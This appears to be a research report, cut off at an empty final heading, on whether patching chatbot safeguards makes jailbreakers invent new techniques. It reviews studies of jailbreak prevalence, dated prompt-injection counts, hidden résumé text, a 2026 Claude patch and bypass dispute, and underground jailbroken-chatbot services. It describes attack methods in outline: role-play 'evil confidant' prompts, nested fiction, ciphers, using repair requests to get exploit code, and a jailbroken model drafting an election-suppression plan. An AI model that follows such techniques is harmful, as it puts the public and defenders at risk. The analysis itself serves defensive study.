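There were too many conversations to read by hand, so the team used software to score text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and counted text scoring above 0.5 as toxic. A conversation was classed as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model wrote toxic text, an unsuccessful one if only the user did, and normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. The team analyzed up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, 103,981 in all.

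They then calculated twelve measures of the messages' complexity, including length, readability, the share of words that are not repeats, and how predictable the text is to a language model. Another measure was how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. They also used the density of references to people and things to estimate how much a reader has to keep in mind.

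The team compared groups of messages using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. Delta runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. The team treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Only three of the 36 comparisons between types of conversation fell outside that range, all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of pairs. The jailbreaks also had slightly less varied vocabulary and were slightly more repetitive.

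Only WildChat had dates over a long enough period to show a trend. On average, users' messages hardly changed in complexity (delta −0.025) or toxicity. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 (delta −0.217) and stayed that way except for a small rise in the last month. Creo and colleagues attribute both changes to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of ordinary conversation while the models' safety improves.

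The models' answers became less toxic in June, and users didn't respond by writing more elaborate messages. This is a useful before-and-after comparison, but the cause probably wasn't a patch against jailbreaks, which worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as before. The new models may have used milder language, or refused more of the crude requests that people make without a jailbreak. In either case, users of jailbreak prompts would have had little to react to.

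Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak is a bigger problem. They judged conversations by their outcome because intent is hard to measure, but toxic language is a poor guide to harmful help. A polite request for help with a weapon, disguised as fiction, counts as normal if it contains no toxic language, and someone who insults the chatbot and gets a rude reply counts as a successful jailbreaker. While cleaning their WildChat sample, Piet and colleagues read 1,200 prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a model and found only 54 jailbreaks. They used a different model and toxicity detector and were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to Creo and colleagues' data, but it suggests that most toxic conversations involve no jailbreak in this report's sense.

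Sorting errors of this kind make groups look more alike than they are. If the normal group contains many real jailbreaks and the jailbreak group contains many ordinary quarrels, the measured difference in complexity will be small even if real jailbreaks are much more complex. Similarly, the trend over time could look flat because thousands of rude messages in the average hide a change among a few hundred real jailbreaks.

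Creo and colleagues accept that their limit may apply only to ordinary users, and that researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy. Experts have already exceeded that limit. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking the safeguards of deployed models. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise inputs and outputs, and some combined several strategies. A public chat log could contain very few attacks like these and still accurately represent the average user.

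### How simple attacks can still diversify

Diversity depends on the differences between messages, so even a perfect measure of each message's complexity would not measure diversity. A hundred prompts can all be short yet each use a different technique, or they can all be long, intricate copies of one prompt.

Suppose jailbreakers use four techniques equally often, and a detector trained in the first month recognises all four. Over the next nine months, people invent six more, each as short and plain as the originals. Each new technique accounts for 1% of attempts, and the original four share the remaining 94%.

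| | First month | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques in use | 4 | 10 |
| Effective number of attacks | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Attempts the old detector misses | 0% | 6% |
| Average complexity of a message | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the detector recognises none of the new techniques, its decline looks much like the one Piet and colleagues measured. A team that measured only complexity would correctly report no change, even though the number of techniques had more than doubled. Neither study rules out that jailbreakers behaved this way in 2023, but this example doesn't show that they did.

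A detector can also fail when attacks haven't diversified. If everybody switches from one jailbreak to another that the detector has never seen, the detector will miss every attempt, but the effective number of attacks will be one both before and after the switch. A rising miss rate therefore shows that attacks have moved away from the training data, which a company needs to know, but it doesn't show whether they have become more varied.

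Other research differs on how varied real attacks are, largely because some sources divide attacks more finely than others. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites WildTeaming, a 2024 project that found thousands of clusters of jailbreak tactics in ordinary conversations with chatbots. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers sorted the entries into only seven families. Of the dialogues, 51% used impersonation or fiction, the family that includes "Do Anything Now". Neither source followed the same group of users over time.

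The dispute over an arms race is partly about what "arms race" means. One meaning is that ordinary users write ever more complicated prompts. Creo and colleagues have some evidence against this, though their definition of a jailbreak weakens that evidence. Another meaning is that detectors go out of date unless somebody maintains them, which Piet and colleagues' results support. The claim that patches make attackers invent techniques faster is different from both, and testing it requires a dated count of techniques.

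### Dated counts from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues made such a count for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document to hijack an AI system that reads it. The attacker is a third party, not the user, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks. The team examined pages that an AI browsing agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026, and kept 30,552 distinct injections for the count. They labelled each one by its method of persuasion, position on the page and goal, then recorded when each combination of the three first appeared. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

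| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Running total | New combinations per 100 injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 202 | 12.8 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 481 | 2.1 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 523 | 1.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 595 | 1.0 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 614 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks keep diversifying. They argue that heavier collection can't explain the growth, because the number of injections rose and fell while the total number of combinations kept rising. But that total is cumulative, so it can't fall even when the number of injections does. Many of the later combinations may have existed from the start and taken longer to find because they were rare. The rate of discovery also fell by about 96% over the year, when we would expect it to rise if attackers were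 inventing new combinations faster and faster.

Attacks may also have become more concentrated in certain types. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of injections that tried to give the AI a new role rose from 21.4% to 34.8%, while the share of multi-step attacks fell from 27.7% to 24.2%. The effective number of attacks could have risen or fallen, depending on the shares of the other 22 types.

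Counting combinations is also not the same as counting techniques, because an old trick that moves from the body of a page to its footer counts as a new combination. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, has a much stricter rule. A new class must subvert the model through a mechanism that no existing class covers, appear in at least three independent public sources and call for a different kind of defence. Under this rule, the constructions that people most often propose as new all fit into existing classes.

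Chen and colleagues' count would also miss any injection that evaded both an existing classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, because they started from pages that one or the other had flagged. These are the attacks that a defence would be most likely to provoke.

Résumés provide a longer record of a simple attack. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. In the dataset that went back furthest, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. More than 90% of the cases contained only extra skills or experience, with no instructions to an AI. Applicants were already using this trick on older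 keyword-matching software in 2019.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the recent fall came from applicants' fear of being caught as employers became more aware of the trick. If so, applicants were deterred. Rejected applicants also rarely learn whether hidden text was the reason, so they have little chance to refine their methods. But the detector looked specifically for hidden text, so an applicant who switched to a visible form of manipulation would have looked the same in the data as one who had given up.

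*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot safeguard classifier sold by the Chinese company Sangfor. Until spring 2026, staff updated it by hand. Each new threat took them 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle at most three or four a month. A largely automated system then cut the time to between 16 and 24 hours. From April to June, it handled 14 of the 15 new threats that required updates. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went back to the staff.

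The company's increase from three or four threats a month to about seven may not mean that faster patching brings more new attacks, because the earlier figure counts only the threats that staff had time to handle, not all that arrived. Many of the 15 were also not new techniques. Ming and colleagues describe six in detail. Three were topics that the classifier had never learned to block, such as help with gambling, and a fourth was role play, which was new to Sangfor's classifier but had been popular with jailbreakers since December 2022.

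The Sangfor case also shows how easy it is to confuse cause and effect. Each update responded to a threat that the previous version had let through, so new attacks and patches would occur close together even if no attacker noticed a patch. If a company patches within a day, the two will appear almost simultaneous in its records. To find out whether the patches provoke attacks, a researcher would need to know when each technique first appeared in the traffic, which may be well before the company noticed it.

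## The Claude Fable 5 patch of June 2026 and the responses to it

Anthropic stated the date and purpose of its June 2026 patch to Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI had not done for its 2023 safeguard. This makes it easier to compare what attackers did before and after the patch. However, the patch reached users on the day the model returned from nearly three weeks offline, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the relaunch.

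Three of the events in the table are each supported only by one person's claim. Two of the claims come from Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who spotted X's new rule against jailbreaking, and the third comes from a security researcher.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | Anthropic |
| 10 June | Pliny claims a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Pliny only; Anthropic disputes it |
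| 12 June | The US government puts export controls on both models after Amazon researchers report a bypass, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone | Anthropic and news reports |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier | Anthropic and news reports |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with the new classifier | Anthropic and news reports |
| 24 July | Pliny claims a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 but does not publish it | Pliny only |
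| 7 August | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology safeguards | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic introduces Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it has paused the general release of new frontier models | Anthropic |
| 5 December | A news site reports that an old bypass still works on Claude | The researcher only |

### The days before the suspension

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported that government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch, according to Anthropic, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

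Pliny first claimed a jailbreak a day after the release. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes a method that used several AI agents and allegedly produced harmful material on hacking and chemistry. Pliny later posted what was supposed to be Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, but Anthropic didn't confirm that it was genuine. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic also denied that the examples showed a bypass of its classifiers. Pliny and Anthropic could both be right about the same answers, because some text that looks alarming is not something the classifiers were meant to stop. For example, Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 allow general descriptions of cyberattacks and help with taking malware apart to see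 how it works.

The export controls ended this first round. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it shut out all its customers. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The greetings stopped working at 9:59 p.m. By then, the public had been able to attack the original Fable 5 for about three and a half days.

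### What the new classifier blocks

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material from this band. Fable 5 had a much wider margin at launch than any earlier Claude model.

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. The company classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

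The new classifier lets through less than 1% of attempts to use Amazon's technique, and Anthropic says the answers in those cases lack the detail an attacker would need. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Their verdict on the old safeguards suggests that the patch was a small addition to a system that already worked well.

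With a 99% block rate, an attacker might still succeed by retrying the same method rather than inventing a new one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the user might well lose their account after 69 blocked requests in a row. The announcement also gives no success rate for related techniques, so it doesn't show how different a technique would have to be from Amazon's to escape the new classifier.

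When the new classifier blocks a programmer's harmless request, the programmer has a reason to reword it, just as an attacker does. In Anthropic's logs, a programmer trying three phrasings to get a bug fixed could look much like an attacker trying three variants of a jailbreak. Anyone counting new wordings after the patch would need some way to separate the two, and the false positives show that Anthropic's classifiers sometimes can't.

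Widening a safeguard also creates jailbreaks by definition, because more requests then count as getting around it. For example, asking an older Claude model to find a simple software flaw was ordinary use, but on Fable 5 the same request could fall inside the safety margin. A user who got an answer by rephrasing it had found a minor jailbreak. The number of recorded jailbreaks could therefore rise after a patch even if people typed exactly what they had typed before.

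### Katie Moussouris's objection

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that Amazon's researchers had not bypassed anything. Anthropic had shown her the report and, she said, was not paying her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that check whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

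Moussouris sees this as the everyday work of people who defend software, who find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false positives in coding after 1 July fit her prediction, although Anthropic hasn't published how many there were.

Moussouris's argument is weaker on what an attacker could do with the same output. A repair reveals the flaw it fixes, and Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) by studying security patches. Someone who asks the model to repair a stranger's program may therefore get a list of the program's weaknesses. Moussouris and Anthropic also disagree somewhat about what the model produced. She describes scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code showing how a flaw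 could be exploited. Anthropic's rules put writing exploits in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block.

How much this matters depends on whether the model found anything that attackers couldn't have found without it. Amazon's test wasn't designed to show that, because the flaws were either already public or planted. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, many weaker models found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the single exploit reproduced it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this evidence, Moussouris was right about the danger of this report, though asking for repairs could one day expose something worse.

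Her objection also affects what the episode can show about attackers. If the report described routine work, the patch didn't take a harmful capability away from anyone. Amazon's researchers had no use for the technique beyond reporting it, and the model was already offline when the press described the technique in mid-June. Selection, in which blocked users look for replacements, requires a large group of attackers who relied on it, and there probably wasn't one on 1 July.

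### The four severity criteria

Anthropic responded to the dispute by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale covers cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
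|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

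A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Staff can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. Given Anthropic's tests on other models, Amazon's bypass would belong at or near the bottom of the scale, yet it led to the model's worldwide suspension. The low rating isn't strong evidence that the government overreacted, because Anthropic wrote the scale after the event and had an interest in rating the event as minor.

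A jailbreak's severity can also fall without a patch. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

None of the criteria measures diversity. Breadth comes closest, but it counts the tasks one jailbreak unlocks, not the number of jailbreaks in use. Ten unrelated minor techniques would be more diverse than one critical technique but much less dangerous.

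The scale could still make the effect of update cadence harder to study. Anthropic plans to use it to decide how to respond to jailbreaks, and to start on temporary countermeasures at once for the most severe cases. Jailbreaks that are public and easy to use will tend to get the fastest patches. People also copy and rework these jailbreaks the most, regardless of how quickly they are patched. If quickly patched jailbreaks were later found to have more variants than slowly patched ones, the only reason might be that they were more popular.

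### Why people kept trying

The patch can't explain Pliny's first claim, which came 20 days before Anthropic announced the patch. Amazon's researchers also found their bypass within three days of the model's release. The release is a better explanation for both, since it gave everyone a new target on the same day, and whoever broke the model first could expect the most attention.

Fame is a plausible motive for Pliny in particular. The supposed system prompt was of little use to a criminal, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat a leaked one as a security risk. But posting it showed a large audience that Pliny could get something from the model that Anthropic had not offered. Money explains the post less well, because a jailbreaker who wants a reward usually has to report the method privately.

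The claim of 24 July is harder to interpret. It came 23 days after the patched model went on sale, soon enough to be a reaction. But the new classifier blocked one way of getting routine work on software flaws, while Pliny claimed a universal jailbreak, and finding one would have been the same task before and after the patch. If the claim is true, it is important, because Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 on 30 June. Because Pliny kept the method private, outsiders can't tell whether it worked, whether it was new or whether Pliny already had it in June. Pliny may have withheld it out of caution, because it didn't work, or to prevent a patch, which is why the makers of "Anarchy" withheld their prompts in 2023.

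Dislike of restrictions could have driven some attempts. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, and its hidden limits on help with AI development had also drawn protests. Anthropic expected those limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement that Willison (2026) quoted, so much of the anger must have come from people the limits never affected. If resentment produces jailbreaks, a patch that blocks more harmless requests should produce more jailbreaks, including from people with no harmful aim. This effect of patching would depend on how many harmless requests the patch blocked, not on how many attacks it stopped.

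Some people attack Claude for reasons unrelated to launches or patches. In October, two weeks before the US midterm elections, journalists at the publication Transformer jailbroke the older Claude Opus 4.6 over a long conversation. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting, with 135 fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to fill comment sections. The election explains the timing, and the choice of model shows that a patch to the newest model may matter little to someone who can get what they want from an older one.

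### Rewards for reporting jailbreaks

Companies also pay people to find jailbreaks. In one early programme, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A later programme, which tested updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered up to $25,000. Both gave participants access to safeguards Anthropic had not yet released.

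The earlier offer paid only for "novel" attacks, so it directly rewarded diversification. Participants earned nothing for a variant of a known jailbreak, however well it worked. Attackers who answer such an offer will produce new techniques at a rate that depends on the prize, even if the company never patches anything.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme to receive cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported its launch together with the return of the models. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention payment, but even an unpaid programme offers recognition and a team that reads the reports. Anyone who began searching for jailbreaks in the first week of July could have been responding to the patch, the return of the model or the new programme.

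Reporting programmes can also make attacks look less diverse than they are. A researcher who reports a technique in confidence usually doesn't post it, so it never enters a public count. A company that opens a programme on the day of a patch might see public jailbreaks fall and credit the patch. In Anthropic's own records, however, reports would rise from the same day.

### Expert hours for a universal jailbreak

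The best evidence on whether safeguards are getting harder to break comes from paid experts, because their motives change less than volunteers' motives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives more detail on the ten-minute and seven-hour attacks that Davies described. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse.

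| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Kind of attack | A publicly known weakness | A newly developed universal jailbreak |
| Result | Success | Success |

The later system took about 40 times as much work to jailbreak as the earlier one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its expert did. It attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including better safety training and live monitoring, and to faster repair of universal jailbreaks that testers report.

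Greater capability alone does not make newer models harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks in a public contest, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Companies have to develop better safeguards separately, and they have done so unevenly. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, so the fortyfold rise shouldn't be read as the trend for jailbreaks in general.

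These figures help distinguish how long an attack takes from how often attackers invent new techniques. Suppose a team has 70 hours. If a known trick breaks a system in 10 minutes, the team can use it 420 times and invent nothing. If each break requires a new technique and takes 7 hours, the team can manage at most ten. At that maximum, successful attacks fall by 98%, while new techniques rise from zero to ten. One could reasonably call this both a success for the defender and diversification by the attackers.

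This applies only to attackers who keep going. A criminal who sells access to a jailbroken model may be willing to spend seven hours on a jailbreak, but many hobbyists won't be. The extra time should therefore reduce the number of people who invent techniques while making those who remain more inventive. The institute's two tests don't show which effect is larger, because they measured only how long one kind of attacker took to succeed once.

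They also can't show what patching did. The institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made both, and the systems differed in their models and safeguards as well as in any patches. Fable 5 can't be put on the same scale, because many testers spent a combined total of thousands of hours on it before launch without succeeding, whereas the seven hours are the time that one attack took. Anthropic did say at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short first round of testing.

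Hours of human work may soon be a poor measure of the effort a jailbreak takes. In February 2026 the institute published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the next one may require mostly computing time.

### The looser biology safeguards and later releases

In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that define what it should block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained it on new examples. The classifier now lets through most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers useful for both medicine and weapons.

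The change could help test whether restrictions themselves provoke jailbreaks. If they do, jailbreak attempts on biology topics should have fallen after 7 August, when about 85% of the diversions disappeared, while attempts on hacking should have continued as before. People with harmful aims should have kept trying in both areas, since the classifier still blocked what they wanted. Anthropic could check this in its records, but it hasn't published the number of attempts by topic. It would again have to account for how a jailbreak is defined, because questions that once needed a trick now get an answer without one.

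Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November. Attackers tend to move to the latest model, so each release makes it harder to follow attacks on any one model for long.

### An old bypass that may still work

The report of 5 December concerns a jailbreak called Inception, which sets one fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, listed eight affected AI products, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The Hacker News (2025) covered the warning that April. Shen and colleagues had already collected similar fictional-world prompts in 2023.

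iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) tells the rest of the story from the researcher's side, and links to an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum as its source. The researcher, working with CERT staff, found seven jailbreaks of large language models, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked those two as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher tried Inception on Claude again and says that exactly the same prompts worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic hasn't answered messages about it.

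If this is right, Anthropic may never have fixed the flaw, or it may have fixed it in one model and lost the fix when it trained the next. The prompts may also work only some of the time, as DAN 5.0 did, and the researcher may have been lucky. The subjects also matter, because the answers that iGuRu.gr lists include recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which a company can guard against less strictly than biological weapons.

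In each case, an attacker who had kept the old prompts would not have needed new ones. An accurate history of jailbreaks has to record when techniques stop working and start working again, as well as when they first appear. Otherwise, researchers could count an old technique that returns after a patch as new and wrongly conclude that the patch led attackers to invent it.

### The missing comparison

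Pliny's claims alone can't show whether the June patch discouraged attackers. One came in the three and a half days before the suspension, and the other came in July, when the patched model was available for 31 days. That is a ninefold drop in the rate of claims, but if two claims landed at random in those 34.5 days, at least one would fall in the first three and a half about one time in five. Jailbreakers are also busiest in the first few days after a launch, so the comparison would favour the patch even with far more data.

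A longer period before the patch would help, but Fable 5 doesn't have one. A researcher would need to compare it with a similar model that was on sale throughout June and July and received no patch, and each obvious candidate has a problem. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model, but only vetted partners could use it, and Anthropic suspended it too. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, but it was weaker and so less attractive to attackers. It also answered the requests that Fable 5 blocked, so the patch sent more people to it. Rival companies' models had their own launches and patches.

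Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a weak comparison for an unpatched Fable 5, even though their makers can't patch the copies that people already have. They are much easier to break, by a factor of about 15 according to Davies, and users can often remove a model's refusals with cheap extra training. Few people would bother to invent a clever jailbreak for a model like that, so a low rate of invention there would be poor evidence of what would have happened to Fable 5 without the patch.

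Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting up the attackers and the patches themselves, as in experiments on "rapid response", where a defender retrains a filter on a few examples of each new jailbreak. With a deployed model, they have to wait for a company to change one thing at a time, and Anthropic may soon do something close to that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with the pace of development. If Anthropic continues to patch the models it already sells, there will be a period with patches and no Anthropic launches. A burst of new techniques after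 one of those patches would be better evidence that patching makes attackers diversify than anything that happened in the summer of 2026, although a rival's launch in the same week could still draw jailbreakers away.

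## Sellers of jailbroken chatbots and attack tools

Some criminals sell chatbots that will write malware or phishing emails on request, usually for a monthly fee. A patch that stops their jailbreak threatens their income, so if patches make anyone invent techniques faster, it should be these sellers. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests that most of them don't invent much. They copy old prompts, open new accounts or switch to another model, because that usually takes less work than inventing a new technique.

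The simplest product is a website that passes each customer's question to a mainstream model with a hidden jailbreak prompt attached. Other sellers run an "uncensored" model, typically an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Still others sell stolen accounts and stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model. A stolen account has the same safeguards as any other, so a buyer who wants malware may still need a jailbreak. A patch can disable the website and hinder some buyers of stolen access, but it doesn't affect an uncensored model running on the seller's own computer.

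### Fourteen services on sale in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They sorted the listings with GPT-4, checked the results by hand, and found only 25 that advertised a malicious AI service. Those 25 listings covered 14 services.

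The first listing, for a service called CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023. The number of listings rose from 2 to 12 in July and August. Patches are an unlikely cause, because public jailbreaks still worked on GPT-3.5 that summer. The rise may have happened because ChatGPT was still new and sellers could see one another's adverts.

The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. The seller of another, DarkBERT, grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took their payments and sent nothing. WormGPT, the best known of the 14, cost €109 a month, and its two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Other buyers complained that they had paid for WormGPT and received nothing, so it is unclear how much of this money bought a working chatbot.

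The table lists the nine services that the researchers could examine.

| Service | Price | What it ran on | State in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak prompt | Available |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak prompt | Available |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, apparently with a jailbreak prompt | Website gone |
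| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Website gone |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model | Available |

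Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code that named the underlying model, and XXXGPT's model was named on its page on Poe, a website for sharing chatbots. For DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT, there were only clues, such as a claim on the chat page or a model's name in the network traffic.

For these three, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text. They sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and trained the classifier on the 15,114 answers. When tested on answers not used in training, about 87% of its attributions to a model were right (precision), and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's answers (recall). Its attributions for the three services matched the clues. But it could only select from the six candidates, so it would have misidentified any service that used a different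 model.

At most five of the nine services needed a jailbreak. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT sent customers' requests with no added prompt to OpenAI's older, weaker models, because those models would write malicious code without a jailbreak.

The products were often poor, and a higher price did not mean better quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, produced code that compiled in 22% of attempts, compared with 57% for Evil-GPT, at $10. The researchers also tested 22 programs meant to exploit two specific software flaws, and none worked. In a survey, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated these chatbots. If customers can't judge quality before they pay, sellers have little reason to spend time on a better jailbreak.

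### EscapeGPT and its public prompt

EscapeGPT went on sale in August 2023. Its seller advertised it as cheaper and better than WormGPT. The claim about quality may have been fair, since two-thirds of its attempts at malicious code compiled and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, detected none of the results.

The researchers inspected the data that EscapeGPT's website sent and found the general name of GPT-3.5 and a setting labelled "jailbreak". They then tried to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Its replies revealed enough of them to show that they cast the model as an "evil confidant" whose job was to break rules. JailbreakChat, the site where members voted on prompts, had a prompt with the same character, who had supposedly "escaped the matrix", and EscapeGPT's seller used the name EscapeMatrix.

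The public prompt probably came first, since Shen and colleagues found that JailbreakChat added nothing after May 2023. Customers therefore seem to have paid $64.98 a month for a free prompt, or a close variant of it, with a website in front. The technique was role play, as in DAN. (Lin and colleagues' summary table classes EscapeGPT as an uncensored model, but the traffic, the classifier and the recovered prompt all indicate GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak.)

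The seller later announced that EscapeGPT was closing but gave no reason, and its website was gone by March 2024. Its prompt had probably not been stopped by a patch when EscapeGPT closed, unless it closed in the last few weeks before the researchers checked. Public jailbreaks kept working under GPT-3.5's general name until OpenAI switched that name to a stricter version on 16 February 2024.

### What happened when a model disappeared

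On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which ended WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. For these three services, the retirement had the same effect as a perfect patch against jailbreaks, although it was not one. The sellers could have moved to GPT-3.5 with a prompt from a public forum, or to an uncensored model. Two months later, Lin and colleagues still recorded all three services as discontinued, so the sellers had neither invented a new method nor switched to another model, at least under the old names.

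In March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts were still online, but only four of the nine services that the researchers had obtained were still available. Counting adverts would therefore have missed most of the closures.

Three of the four surviving services relied on jailbreak prompts, most of which would have become much less effective on GPT-3.5 after the February switch. The sellers may have updated their prompts or kept selling ones that no longer worked. The researchers had tested the quality of the services in September and October 2023, so their results can't show which happened.

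By June 2024 new names had appeared on the same forums, including EvilAI, Abrax666 and Machiavelli GPT, which was advertised as an upgraded FraudGPT. A new name doesn't imply a new technique, or even a new seller. There was also a second "Dark-GPT", and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examined 16,106 forum listings, describes yet another DarkGPT, a script that a forum user shared for running any of several uncensored models at home. Whether or not its author was connected to the original service, no AI company can shut the script down by retiring a model.

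### The services of 2025 and 2026

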